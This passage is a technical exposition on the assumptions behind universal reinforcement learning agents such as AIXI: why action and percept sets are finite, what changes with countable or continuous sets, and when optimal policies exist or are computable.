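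If there are finitely many actions, the agent can always pick a best one. AIXI's formula takes a maximum in every cycle, and an infinite set of numbers may not have a maximum. If action $n$ earns $1-1/n$, for example, every action is worse than the next.

A finite lifetime $m$ keeps the undiscounted total reward finite, so policies can be compared by their totals. Hutter says that he made $m$ finite mainly for this reason, not for computability. But finite sets of actions and percepts and a finite $m$ also help with computability, because they leave only finitely many deterministic policies. With two actions, two percepts and three cycles, a deterministic policy chooses an action for each possible sequence of percepts so far. That is $1+2+4=7$ choices, so there are $2^7=128$ policies, and a program given the environment can try them all.

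Hutter needs the lower limit of 0 on rewards only for AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and gives each one time $t$ per cycle.

He adds that many of his theorems hold in a more general form without some or all of these conditions. So by his account, Assumption 6 mostly keeps the proofs short.

### What other models assume

Most later work kept the finite sets. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses them to build a class of environments large enough to contain other agents that learn about the same class. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare models that predict the environment, the agent or both together. An exception is *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and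 colleagues, 2023), which is about problems where the best agents never stop learning. It allows any countable set, meaning one whose members can be listed one after another, possibly without end.

| Work | Actions | Percepts | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | finite | finite | from 0 to $r_{max}$, over finitely many cycles |
| Legg and Hutter | finite | finite | rational numbers from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1 |
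| Leike and colleagues | finite | finite | from 0 to 1, discounted |
| Abel and colleagues | countable, at least two | countable, at least one observation | any function of action and observation, with bounded overall performance |
| Baltieri and colleagues | finite, at least two | finite, at least two observations | none |

The minimum sizes of the action and observation sets exclude trivial cases. An agent with only one possible action has nothing to decide, and an agent with only one possible observation learns nothing from observing.

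Countable sets make the 2023 definition more general but also weaken it. Under this definition, a problem is continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents keep learning forever. In the example where action $n$ earns $1-1/n$, no agent is best, so the condition holds trivially, even though the problem doesn't require endless learning. Finite sets would remove this example but not every such case, because the definition also lets the modeller restrict the available agents and choose almost any bounded measure of performance.

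The 2025 paper on plasticity and empowerment by Abel, Bowling and colleagues went back to finite sets. One likely reason is that it measures influence as an amount of information. A single signal from a set of size $n$ carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, but a signal from an infinite set can carry infinitely many bits on average.

### Writing signals on a tape

Another reason for finite sets is that the models describe agent and environment as Turing machines, which can only exchange signals that they can write down in finitely many symbols. However, there can be infinitely many such signals, even under Hutter's rule that no code word may be the beginning of another. For example, the code words 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on satisfy this rule.

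Any element of a countable set can therefore be written on the tape as a finite string, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't all be, because there are more of them than finite strings. This is probably why Legg and Hutter ask for rational rewards, which can each be written exactly as two whole numbers.

The proof by Leike and colleagues that some reflective oracle is limit computable depends on such coding. A question to the oracle consists of a program, a finite binary string as input and a rational number $p$, and the oracle's answer indicates whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Since all three parts have finite descriptions, an algorithm can list every possible question. At stage $k$, it searches for answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, that are consistent with each other and close to its earlier answers. It has finitely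 many candidates to check, and if none works it backtracks. The answers eventually settle on an oracle. An agent that consults this oracle passes it the history as a finite binary string, so it couldn't ask about a history containing even one percept with infinitely many arbitrary digits.

### Finite resolution and channel capacity

Some theorists also defend the finite sets as realistic. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a robot that moves its motors, sends data over a network and receives data from cameras and other sensors. He justifies dividing its life into time steps on the grounds that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies, though he admits that the division seems unnatural because the world changes continuously. He considers finite sets of actions and percepts very natural because only a finite amount of information can pass in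 one step. As a weaker assumption, he suggests compact sets, such as closed intervals, on which every continuous function reaches a maximum.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from the late 1940s, lets us put a number on this. The capacity of a noisy channel is the highest rate at which it can carry messages with an error rate as low as we like. For a signal of average power $S$ that uses a frequency band $B$ hertz wide, with random (Gaussian) noise of power $N$, the capacity in bits per second is

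$$C=B\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{S}{N}\Big).$$

Suppose a microphone line has a bandwidth of 20 kHz, roughly the range of human hearing, and the signal has a million times the power of the noise. Then $\log_2(1{,}000{,}001)\approx 19.93$, so the capacity is about 400,000 bits per second. A rough count gives the same figure. A signal with bandwidth $B$ is determined by $2B$ values per second, here 40,000. A power ratio of one million is an amplitude ratio of 1,000, so the receiver can distinguish about 1,000 levels per value, or about 10 bits. An agent that acts every 10 milliseconds would get about 4,000 bits per cycle from this line.

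However, the formula limits how much information gets through, not how many values are possible. The voltage at the end of the line is still a real number, although its digits beyond a certain point carry almost no information about what the sender meant. The limit also depends on the noise. Each time the noise power falls by another factor of a million, the capacity rises by about 400,000 bits per second, and without any noise it would be infinite. Shannon's result therefore supports the claim that an agent loses little by rounding its percepts finely enough, but it doesn't show that only finitely many percepts exist.

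### Resolution belongs to the device

One objection is that finite resolution is a property of the sensor, not of the world. Replacing a thermometer that shows whole degrees with one that shows tenths makes the percept set ten times as large, although the room stays the same. A policy for the old thermometer can't be used unchanged with the new one, because it is defined on different histories.

The reply is that the assumption only concerns signals. The environment may contain a real-valued temperature, as long as what it sends to the agent comes from a finite set. This answers the objection as far as the definitions go, but rounding can make the next percept harder to predict. Suppose an unheated room cools by exactly 0.3 degrees per cycle and the thermometer rounds down to whole degrees. At 20.8 degrees it shows 20, and it will show 20 again in the next cycle. At 20.2 degrees it also shows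 20, but the next reading will be 19. If the agent received the exact temperature, it could predict the next one from the latest alone. With rounded readings, it has to remember how long the thermometer has shown 20, which happens three or four times in a row after a fall from 21.

So rounding can turn a Markov decision process into a partially observable one. The model with complete histories can represent both, but the agent now needs memory to infer what a better sensor would have measured directly.

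### A finite set has no notion of closeness

If the percept set is only a set, the thermometer readings 20.1, 20.2 and 35 are just three different labels, even though 20.1 is close to 20.2 and far from 35. Apart from the reward, the definitions of history, policy and value depend only on whether two percepts are the same, so we could shuffle the labels without changing any theorem. An agent that treats readings as labels might learn from a hundred trials what the heater does at 20.1 degrees and still know nothing about what it does at 20.2.

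The states in Hutter's model are complete histories. He sees no obvious universal similarity relation between them, and therefore no general way to reduce their number. He also observes that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms succeed when the set of states is small, or when generalisation has effectively made it small.

AIXI avoids part of this problem, because its hypotheses are programs, and programs can calculate with the codes of the percepts. If the codes are ordinary binary numbers, one short program can express "the temperature falls by 0.3 per cycle" for all readings at once. If the codes for 1,000 readings are assigned at random, the program also needs a table that undoes the shuffle. For a typical shuffle, this table takes $\log_2(1000!)$ bits, about 8,500.

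*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an error bound that shows how large this effect could be. The bound is for Solomonoff's predictor, which applies a universal mixture to sequences without actions. On a sequence that some program generates, the predictor makes at most about 1.4 errors per bit of the program's length. If the rule for the room takes 100 bits, the bound is about 140 errors with the natural code and about 12,000 with the shuffled one. The actual numbers may be much lower, but the difference between the bounds shows that, for an agent of this kind, closeness depends on the code and the programming language, not on the finite set itself.

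### Messages of unlimited length

A text interface allows infinitely many messages if they can be arbitrarily long, even though there are finitely many letters and finitely many messages of any given length. The set of messages is still countable, because we can list them in order of length.

The modeller can make the sets of actions and percepts finite again by treating each letter of a message as a separate signal, with the other side sending an empty signal until the message is complete. A message then takes many cycles, which changes the discounting. The same happens when a language model's actions are tokens rather than whole replies.

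The other option is to limit the length. For percepts this often does little harm. Suppose each word the environment sends has probability at least 1/2 of ending its message, whatever came before. A message then has more than 20 words with probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A model that allows only 20 words is exact until the first longer message arrives, just as the interface model was exact until something bypassed its channels, so the same formula applies, $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$. With $\delta=2^{-20}$ and $\gamma=0.999$, the error in value is at most about 0.001. The same limit would be useless in an environment whose messages usually run to 1,000 words, so no single limit works for all environments.

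Limiting the actions can greatly reduce an agent's reward, even if the agent would rarely have chosen the excluded ones. For example, if the environment only rewards messages of more than 20 words, an agent limited to 20 words earns nothing. The limit removes options that the best policy may need, whereas a limit on percepts only makes the model slightly wrong about rare events.

### What remains infinite

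Even if the only percepts are 0 and 1, there are uncountably many infinite histories, although the finite histories are countable. An infinite sequence of percepts is then an infinite string of bits, and no list contains all such strings. Given any list, we can build a string that differs from the first string in its first bit, from the second string in its second bit, and so on. This new string differs from every string on the list.

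If the percepts are fair coin tosses, every infinite string of them has probability 0. The theory therefore assigns a probability to the set of all infinite histories that begin with a given finite history. These probabilities determine all the others, so with finitely many actions and percepts, the chain rule is enough to define all the probabilities. With continuous percepts, even a single cycle would require probability densities.

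There are also uncountably many environments, since the coin could land heads with any probability $r$ between 0 and 1. For most values of $r$, no program can compute the digits, so Legg and Hutter need a separate assumption that the environment's probabilities are computable. Some object that this assumption is too strong, but they reply that no known law of physics, including those of quantum theory and chaos, violates it. They also argue that even if the universe were uncomputable, a computable approximation would be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations.

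This works for the coin with an uncomputable $r$. The universal mixture doesn't contain that coin, but it contains a coin for every rational probability, including some as close to $r$ as we like. Solomonoff's predictor never becomes right about everything in the infinite future, but Leike shows that it is wrong about the next toss in only a vanishing fraction of cycles.

### Two actions, two observations and infinitely many states

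A finite interface also doesn't limit how much of the past an agent has to remember. Two histories are in the same predictive state if, for every possible sequence of later actions, they give the same probabilities for the later observations. An agent that knows the predictive state can forget the rest of the history without predicting any worse. Baltieri and colleagues give an example with two actions, two observations and infinitely many predictive states.

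The environment contains one hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, a sensor displays the bit but shows the wrong value with probability $\eta$, which is less than 1/2. Let $p$ be the probability that the bit is 1, given the history. If the agent holds and the sensor shows 1, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

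$$p'=\frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)}.$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ are easier to work with. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by $(1-\eta)/\eta$, and each reading of 0 divides them by the same number. For $\eta=0.2$ this factor is 4. The table starts from even odds and shows what happens if the agent keeps holding.

| Readings so far | Odds that the bit is 1 | Probability $p$ | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
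|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 1, 1 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 64 | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 256 | 0.996 | 0.798 |

The last column is $\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$, which increases with $p$, so two histories with different values of $p$ always give different predictions for the next hold. The readings "1" and "1, 1, 0" lead to the same state because only the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset matters. This difference can be any whole number, so there are infinitely many predictive states, even though the environment has only two hidden states.

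The states far from zero are almost alike, since the last column never exceeds 0.8. A nine-state model that keeps only the differences from −4 to 4, and ignores further 1s once the count has reached 4, is therefore accurate on average, but it fails badly on some histories. For example, after ten 1s and then four 0s, the true difference is 6 and the next reading is 1 with probability 0.80. The shortened count has gone from 4 down to 0, so the model gives 0.50. Such failures are rare, because if the bit is 1, the probability of four wrong readings in a row is only 0.0016.

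The number of states also depends on what the agent does. Baltieri and colleagues connect the environment to a simple controller that resets, holds once, holds again if the reading after the first hold was 1, and then starts over. Five states are enough to predict everything this pair will do: one before the reset, two before the first hold, and two before the second hold, with the two states in each case depending on whether the reading after the reset was 1 or 0. With $\eta=0.2$, the chance that the next reading is 1 is 0.5 before the reset, 0.68 or 0.32 before the first hold, and 0.765 or 0.5 before the second.

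More generally, they prove that a model of the environment restricted to the actions the agent may take needs at most one more state than the model of the agent and environment together. The extra state handles all other actions, and its only output is an error symbol. In the example, this gives six states. A model fitted to records of this controller could predict them as well as possible and still not predict what would follow a third hold in a row, which an agent would need to know before deciding whether to try one.

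## When is there a best policy, and can it be computed?

With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal value $V^*_\nu$ always exists, but this doesn't guarantee that any policy reaches it. Under Hutter's Assumption 6, a best policy exists because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. An agent that discounts and lives forever has infinitely many policies, so we need to prove that a best one exists.

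### A proof for finitely many actions

The usual proof that a best policy exists treats each policy as a point in a space and the value as a function on that space. If the space is compact and the function is continuous, the function reaches a maximum at some point, which is a best policy.

For a single decision with two actions, a distribution over actions is a pair $(p, 1-p)$, which is a point on a line segment. With three actions, it is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic choices. With $n$ actions, the distributions form a simplex, the corresponding shape in $n$ dimensions. A simplex is closed and bounded, so it is compact.

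A policy picks one point of the simplex for every history. The space of policies is therefore a product of simplices, one for each history:

$$\Pi=\prod_{h\in(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*}\Delta\mathcal{A}.$$

A sequence of policies converges in this space if its action probabilities converge after each history separately. Any product of compact sets is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, so $\Pi$ is compact. If we can list the histories, we can also prove this directly. Given any infinite sequence of policies, we keep a subsequence whose probabilities converge after the first history on the list. From this we keep a subsequence that also converges after the second history, and so on. We then take the first policy from the first subsequence, the second policy from the second, and so on, which gives a subsequence of the original that converges after every history.

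We still have to show that the value is continuous. Suppose the policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ converge to $\pi$, and consider the first $N$ cycles. Since there are finitely many percepts, there are finitely many histories of length $N$. By the chain rule, the probability of each history is a product that includes $N$ of the policy's probabilities, so it converges too. The expected reward from these cycles is a finite sum of these probabilities times rewards, so it also converges. All later rewards together add at most $\gamma^N$ to the value under any policy. At $\gamma=0.95$, for example, everything after cycle 104 adds less than 0.005. We can make this remainder as small as we like by choosing $N$ large enough, so the value of $\pi_n$ converges to the value of $\pi$. The value is therefore continuous, and some policy reaches the maximum.

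### Countably many percepts

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of this proof that does use finite percepts. The distance between two deterministic policies is $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the first cycle in which they can choose different actions. The space of policies is compact because, for any $t$, policies can behave in only finitely many different ways during the first $t$ cycles.

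With infinitely many percepts this fails. Let the percepts be 1, 2, 3, …, and let policy $\pi_n$ take action 1 in cycle 2 if the first percept was $n$, and action 0 in all other cases. Any two of these policies first differ in cycle 2, so their distance is $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ and no subsequence converges. The same policies do converge in the product of simplices, because after any first percept $k$, every $\pi_n$ with $n>k$ takes action 0. Their limit is the policy that always takes action 0.

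The compactness argument above works unchanged for countably many percepts, since we can still list the histories. Proving continuity takes one more step, because there are now infinitely many histories of length $N$. After any history and action, finitely many percepts together have all but a small fraction $\eta$ of the probability. There are only finitely many actions, so collecting these percepts for every action still gives a finite set. Repeating this for $N$ cycles gives a finite set of histories, and under any policy the actual history falls outside this set with probability at most $N\eta$. For instance, if percept $k$ always has probability $2^{-k}$, the first 17 percepts cover 104 cycles with probability above 0.999. The earlier argument then applies to the finite set of histories, and the others change the value by at most $N\eta$.

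### Uncountably many percepts

With uncountably many percepts the product of simplices is still compact, but the value stops being continuous. Suppose the first percept is a random number $x$, uniform between 0 and 1, and in cycle 2 the agent earns 1 for "press" and 0 for "wait". Consider the policies that press unless $x$ is on some finite list. Each of them presses with probability 1. As the lists grow to include every number, the policies converge after each single percept to "always wait", which earns nothing. (No sequence of finite lists can include every number, but compactness of an uncountable product involves a wider notion of convergence that allows all finite lists at once.)

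Dynamic programming avoids this problem by working with values instead of policies. Let $W_0(h)=0$ for every history $h$, and define

$$W_{N+1}(h)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,W_N(hae)\;\big|\;h,a\big],$$

where the expectation is over the next percept $e$ and its reward $r$. Then $W_N(h)$ is the most that the agent can expect to earn in the next $N$ cycles. Later cycles add at most $\gamma^N$, so $W_N$ converges to the optimal value $V^*$, and $V^*$ satisfies the same equation with $V^*$ on both sides.

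For the expectation to exist, $W_N$ must be measurable, which roughly means that the set of histories where it exceeds any given number has a probability. With finitely many actions this is automatic, because the maximum of finitely many measurable functions is measurable. The agent can then put its actions in a fixed order and take the first one that reaches the maximum. This policy is measurable too, because finitely many inequalities between measurable functions determine after which histories the agent takes each action.

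We can show that the policy is optimal by applying the equation for $V^*$ to itself $N$ times. This expresses $V^*(h)$ as the policy's expected reward over the next $N$ cycles plus a remainder of at most $\gamma^N$. The policy's value is therefore at least $V^*(h)-\gamma^N$ for every $N$, so it equals $V^*(h)$.

This argument does not depend on the size of the percept set. Suppose each percept is a brightness $x$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the next reward is $x$ if the agent bets on "bright" and $1-x$ if it bets on "dark". The agent can receive uncountably many percepts, but its best policy is to bet on "bright" whenever $x\ge\tfrac12$ and on "dark" otherwise, which earns 3/4 on average.

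The dynamic programming argument also gives a stronger result than the first proof. Its policy is deterministic and optimal after every history, whereas a policy with the highest value at the start may choose bad actions after histories that it never produces. Lattimore and Hutter remark that without finite actions and observations they would have to settle for ε-optimal policies. For discounted rewards, settling for ε-optimality is necessary only when the action set is infinite.

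### A missing action and a reward that jumps

In the game where action $n$ earns $1-1/n$, which has no best action, the proof fails at its first step because the set of distributions over actions isn't compact. The deterministic choices "action 1", "action 2" and so on don't converge to any distribution, because the probability moves to ever higher action numbers. The environment causes no other problem, and the failure occurs even with a single cycle.

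*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with only two actions, 0 and 1. The agent receives a single reward, $1-1/t$, in the first cycle $t$ in which it takes action 1, and there is no discounting. It must take action 1 at some point to get any reward, but waiting one more cycle always earns more, so no policy is best.

Here the policies do form a compact space, but the utility function is not continuous. As $t$ grows, the policies "act in cycle $t$" converge to "wait forever", which is also a policy, but their rewards approach 1 while waiting forever earns 0. Wyeth and Hutter call a utility function on infinite histories continuous if, for every history, the utilities of all histories that begin with the same $n$ cycles approach its own utility as $n$ grows. In the waiting game, a history that starts with a million cycles of waiting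 may still earn almost 1 or nothing. They show that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function. With finitely many actions and percepts, the space of infinite histories is compact too, so continuity means that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a cycle after which nothing can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$. A continuous utility therefore always discounts the distant future in this weak sense, even if it is not a sum of rewards.

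Geometric discounting repairs the waiting game. Waiting from cycle $t$ to cycle $t+1$ now multiplies the reward by

$$\gamma\cdot\frac{1-\frac{1}{t+1}}{1-\frac1t}=\gamma\,\frac{t^2}{t^2-1},$$

which exceeds 1 only while $t^2<1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.95$ it is best to act in cycle 5, and at $\gamma=0.999$ in cycle 32.

Some undiscounted sums are harmless, and Lattimore and Hutter try to include them by requiring that expected future reward te​nds to 0 under every policy. But the waiting game meets this condition and has no best policy. It meets the condition because no reward remains after a policy acts, and a policy that never acts receives none. Their continuity proof compares policies that agree for the first $t$ cycles and lets $t$ grow, which works only if the remaining reward shrinks to 0 at a common rate for all policies. Their existence theorem therefore needs this stronger condition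 when the discount weights have an infinite sum. Geometric discounting satisfies it, since the remaining reward is at most $\gamma^t$ under any policy.

They also describe an agent that waits forever for a different reason. In a similar game, acting at once earns 1/2, acting one cycle later earns 2/3, and the reward keeps rising the longer the agent waits. The agent counts only the rewards of the current cycle and the next. Its best plan in every cycle is to wait once and then act, but in the next cycle it makes the same plan again, so it never acts and earns nothing. A best policy may therefore exist at every moment and still earn the agent nothing if its way of discounting makes it change its plans.

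### What replaces finite actions?

We can try to give the game with rewards $1-1/n$ a best action by adding a limit action, ∞. The action set is then compact, since the actions 1, 2, 3, … converge to ∞. If ∞ has reward 1, it is the best action. If it has reward 1/2, there is still no best action, because the reward drops at the limit, as in the waiting game.

If the value jumps up at a limit, a best action can still exist. For example, if action $n$ earns $\tfrac12(1-1/n)$ and ∞ earns 1, then ∞ is best. Functions that may jump up at a limit but never down are called upper semicontinuous, and on a compact set they reach a maximum. So the natural replacement for a finite action set is a compact one, with values that are upper semicontinuous in the action.

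To keep this property through all the steps of dynamic programming, we need conditions on the environment. In one standard pair of conditions, the expected reward after each history is upper semicontinuous in the action, and the expectation of every bounded measurable function of the next percept is continuous in the action. A motor that moves to position $a$ with a small Gaussian error meets the second condition, because a slight change in $a$ shifts the bell curve only slightly. A motor that stops exactly at $a$ fails it, because the function that is 1 at position 0.5 and 0 elsewhere has expectation 1 for $a=0.5$ and 0 for every other $a$. For such motors, a second version of the theorem requires continuous expectations only for continuous functions, but it also requires rewards and percepts to depend on the history in a suitably continuous way.

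Even if a best action exists after every history, the agent also needs a measurable rule for picking one. With finitely many actions, it can take the first best action on a list. If the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, it can take the smallest best action, which exists because the best actions form a closed set. This rule is measurable if, for every $c$ in $[0,1]$, the set of histories after which it picks an action of at most $c$ is measurable. These are the histories for which the highest value over $[0,c]$ equals the highest value over $[0,1]$. If the value is continuous in the action, we can compute both from the rational actions alone. There are only countably many of those, so the set is measurable. Measurable selection theorems, such as the one Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski proved in 1965, show that such rules exist for more general action sets.

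### Blackwell's results

In a 1965 paper, the statistician David Blackwell worked out which results about discounted dynamic programming remain true without compactness or continuity. He considered Markov decision processes with bounded rewards and very general state sets, which may be uncountable. His results also apply to the agents in this model, because a history can serve as the state.

| Action set | What always exists | What may not exist |
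|---|---|---|
| finite | an optimal policy | – |
| countable | an ε-optimal policy for every $\varepsilon>0$ | an optimal policy |
| uncountable | for any distribution over starting states, a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 | a policy within ε of the best from every starting state |

In each row the policy that exists can be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

If the action set is countable, the agent can go through the actions in order and take the first one whose value is within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ of the best. It may lose up to this much in every cycle, but with discounting the losses add up to at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon$. In the game with rewards $1-1/n$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this means taking action 100 every time.

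The failure in the last row depends on a fact from set theory. Some measurable regions of the unit square have a projection onto the horizontal axis that isn't measurable. (Measurable here means Borel, so the set can be built from intervals or rectangles in countably many steps.) Let $B$ be such a region, and suppose the agent sees a number $x$, chooses a number $a$, and earns 1 if the point $(x,a)$ lies in $B$ and 0 otherwise. Every $x$ has a best action, because the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. But a policy within, say, 1/2 of the best everywhere would have a positive expected reward exactly when $x$ is in the projection of $B$. No measurable policy can do this, because its expected reward would be a measurable function of $x$, which would make the projection measurable.

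This obstacle has little to do with decision making. In their 1978 book on stochastic optimal control, Bertsekas and Shreve recover ε-optimal policies by allowing a wider class of measurable functions. But no such change of definition produces a best action in the game with rewards $1-1/n$.

### Computing the best action in a known environment

None of these existence proofs requires an algorithm that finds the policy. If the agent knows the environment, the action and percept sets are finite, and $N$ cycles remain, the agent can use the recursion for $W_N$ as an algorithm, called expectimax. It starts at the last cycle, calculates the expected reward of each action after every possible history, keeps the highest, and works backwards. If all the probabilities and rewards are rational, the calculation is exact and always finishes, though it may take an astronomical number of steps.

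Fractions are a special case, though. In general, a number is computable if some program can approximate it to any precision we ask for. If two computable numbers are different, we can find out which is larger by calculating enough digits. If they are equal, we can keep calculating digits forever without learning that they are equal.

The Two Coins Game shows how this affects the choice of an action. Guesses of 1 and 2 are equally good when the probability $p$ of heads is exactly 2/3. We can define $p$ from any computer program as follows. If the program never stops, $p=2/3$. If it stops after $s$ steps, $p=\tfrac23+2^{-s}/10$ when its output is 1 and $p=\tfrac23-2^{-s}/10$ otherwise. This $p$ is computable, because running the program for $k$ steps is enough to find $p$ to within $2^{-k}$.

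Suppose some algorithm could find an optimal guess for every program. We could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and chooses its output so that the algorithm's guess is not optimal. A guess of 0 is never optimal here, so the algorithm must return 1 or 2. If it returns 2, the program outputs 0, so $p<2/3$ and the only optimal guess is 1. If it returns 1, the program outputs 1, so the only optimal guess is 2. Therefore no such algorithm exists, even if it may return either guess when two are tied.

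We can turn this into one computable environment that first displays the number of a randomly chosen program and then runs the game with the corresponding coins. This environment has an optimal policy but no computable one. For each chosen program, the answer is "1" or "2", so some program prints it, but no single program prints the right answer for all of them.

In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) points out that the same problem affects Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also compares real-valued action values. In practice, programmers avoid it by stopping at some precision. He also shows that the maximum itself remains computable. For two values it is

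$$\max\{x,y\}=\frac{x+y+|x-y|}{2},$$

and we can calculate the right-hand side to any precision without comparing $x$ and $y$. An agent can therefore compute how much its best action is worth without being able to tell which action that is.

Katayama tries to make ties improbable. His agent resembles AIXI, but its hypotheses are programs in languages where every program stops. He suggests reducing each program's initial weight by a random fraction of at most $2^{-64}$. If all rewards are positive, two actions then have different values with probability 1, so every comparison finishes. The agent is optimal for the changed weights and only nearly optimal for the original ones, but such a small difference hardly matters because the original weights were themselves a choice.

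The other remedy is to accept an ε-optimal policy. The agent calculates every action's value to within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ and takes the action with the highest estimate. This calculation always finishes, and the agent loses at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ in value per cycle, or $\varepsilon$ in total. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same idea with a fixed precision of $\varepsilon/2$, which is too coarse because the losses from later cycles add up. Its conclusion that ε-optimal policies are computable in a known computable environment still holds with the finer precision.

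### How far from computable is AIXI?

The problem is harder for AIXI, because programs can only approximate the universal mixture from below. Leike and Hutter measure the difficulty with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the extra information an algorithm would need to solve them. Computable problems form the level $\Delta_1$. The limit computable problems form $\Delta_2$, and an algorithm can solve them if it can look up whether any given program halts. At $\Delta_3$, it can also look this up for programs that use such lookups themselves, and so on.

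Limit computable problems are the hardest ones that ordinary programs can approximate. Leike and Hutter therefore argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable if it is to guide practical research. Their upper bounds are:

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| knows its environment, which is computable | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
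| AIXI, infinite lifetime, counting all rewards | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI, infinite lifetime, counting only histories that never end | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

In every row, settling for ε-optimality lowers the level by one. This is because an algorithm that keeps improving its estimates of the action values may never settle on an action if two are exactly tied, since their estimates may change places forever. If it needs only an ε-optimal action, it can keep its current recommendation until another action looks better by some fixed margin. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ may shrink to 0 over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent can eventually come as close to optimal as we like.

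The last two rows differ because the universal mixture leaves some probability unassigned, which we can read as a chance that the interaction ends. Hutter's original definition for infinite lifetimes counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, whereas the Bellman equation counts every reward the agent receives. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the interaction, while the other earns 0.01 and lets it continue forever without further rewards. The agent chooses 0.01 under the original definition and 1 under the Bellman equation. The Bellman version gives the more sensible choice and is also easier to approximate.

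AIXI isn't computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, there would be a computable environment that simulates AIXI, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 forever once it does anything else. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. As AIXI keeps receiving zeros, it learns to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But it could expect at least $w$ by deviating, so at some point AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

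This proof doesn't rule out a computable ε-optimal policy, because $\varepsilon$ may be larger than $w$. Leike and Hutter rule one out for particular universal machines that they construct. With one of these machines, even a finite-lifetime AIXI that is ε-optimal for $\varepsilon=1/9$ could solve the halting problem. With another, an ε-optimal AIXI under the original infinite-lifetime definition isn't limit computable. Their statement that AIXI is not limit computable therefore applies to that definition with specially chosen machines. For the Bellman version, their bounds leave open whether the exactly optimal policy is limit computable.

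### A single choice with no computable answer

With finitely many actions, any single decision has a computable best action, since some program prints it. With a continuous range of actions, there may be no computable best action. Ernst Specker proved in 1959 that some computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 doesn't reach its maximum at any computable number.

We can build such a function by covering all computable numbers between 0 and 1 with short intervals. We number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them side by side, giving program $n$ the precision $2^{-n-2}$ as input. If it outputs a number, we draw an interval of length $2^{-n-1}$ centred on that number. Every computable number between 0 and 1 lies in one of these intervals, because some program approximates it to any requested precision. But the total length of the intervals is at most $\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac12$,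 so they leave at least half of the length between 0 and 1 uncovered.

Now number the intervals in the order in which we find them, and let $d_s(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearer end of interval $s$ if $x$ lies inside it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for action $x$ is

$$f(x)=1-\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}2^{-s}d_s(x).$$

This function is continuous, and it is computable because the first few intervals determine it to high precision. It equals 1 at every uncovered number and is less than 1 everywhere else. The best actions are therefore exactly the uncovered numbers, none of which is computable.

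The action set here is compact, the reward is continuous, the environment is computable and the agent makes only one decision. A best action exists by the existence proof, but no algorithm can output the digits of one. This can happen only if there are many best actions, because if a computable function on the interval has only one maximum point, that point is computable. In Specker's case there are so many that a number drawn uniformly at random from the interval is a best action with probability at least 1/2.

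An agent that accepts a small loss can compute a suitable action. The slope of $f$ is never steeper than 1, so at least one of the 100 actions 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995 has a reward within 0.005 of the maximum. If the agent calculates all 100 rewards to within 0.0025 and takes the action with the highest result, it loses at most 0.01.

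## Can an agent predict and learn when percepts can take infinitely many values?

AIXI can choose good actions only if its mixture of environments learns to predict percepts. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a universal mixture does this for sequences of bits, and Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended the result to every finite alphabet (set of possible signals). Because the size of the alphabet doesn't appear in the error bound, much of the result may still hold when there are infinitely many possible percepts.

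### Solomonoff's bound

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\xi$ the mixture and $w_\mu$ the weight of $\mu$ in the mixture before the first cycle. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $w_\mu$ times the true environment, so for every sequence of percepts

$$\xi(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})\;\ge\;w_\mu\,\mu(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

The bound follows from this inequality. We compare the two predictions for cycle $t$ by their relative entropy,

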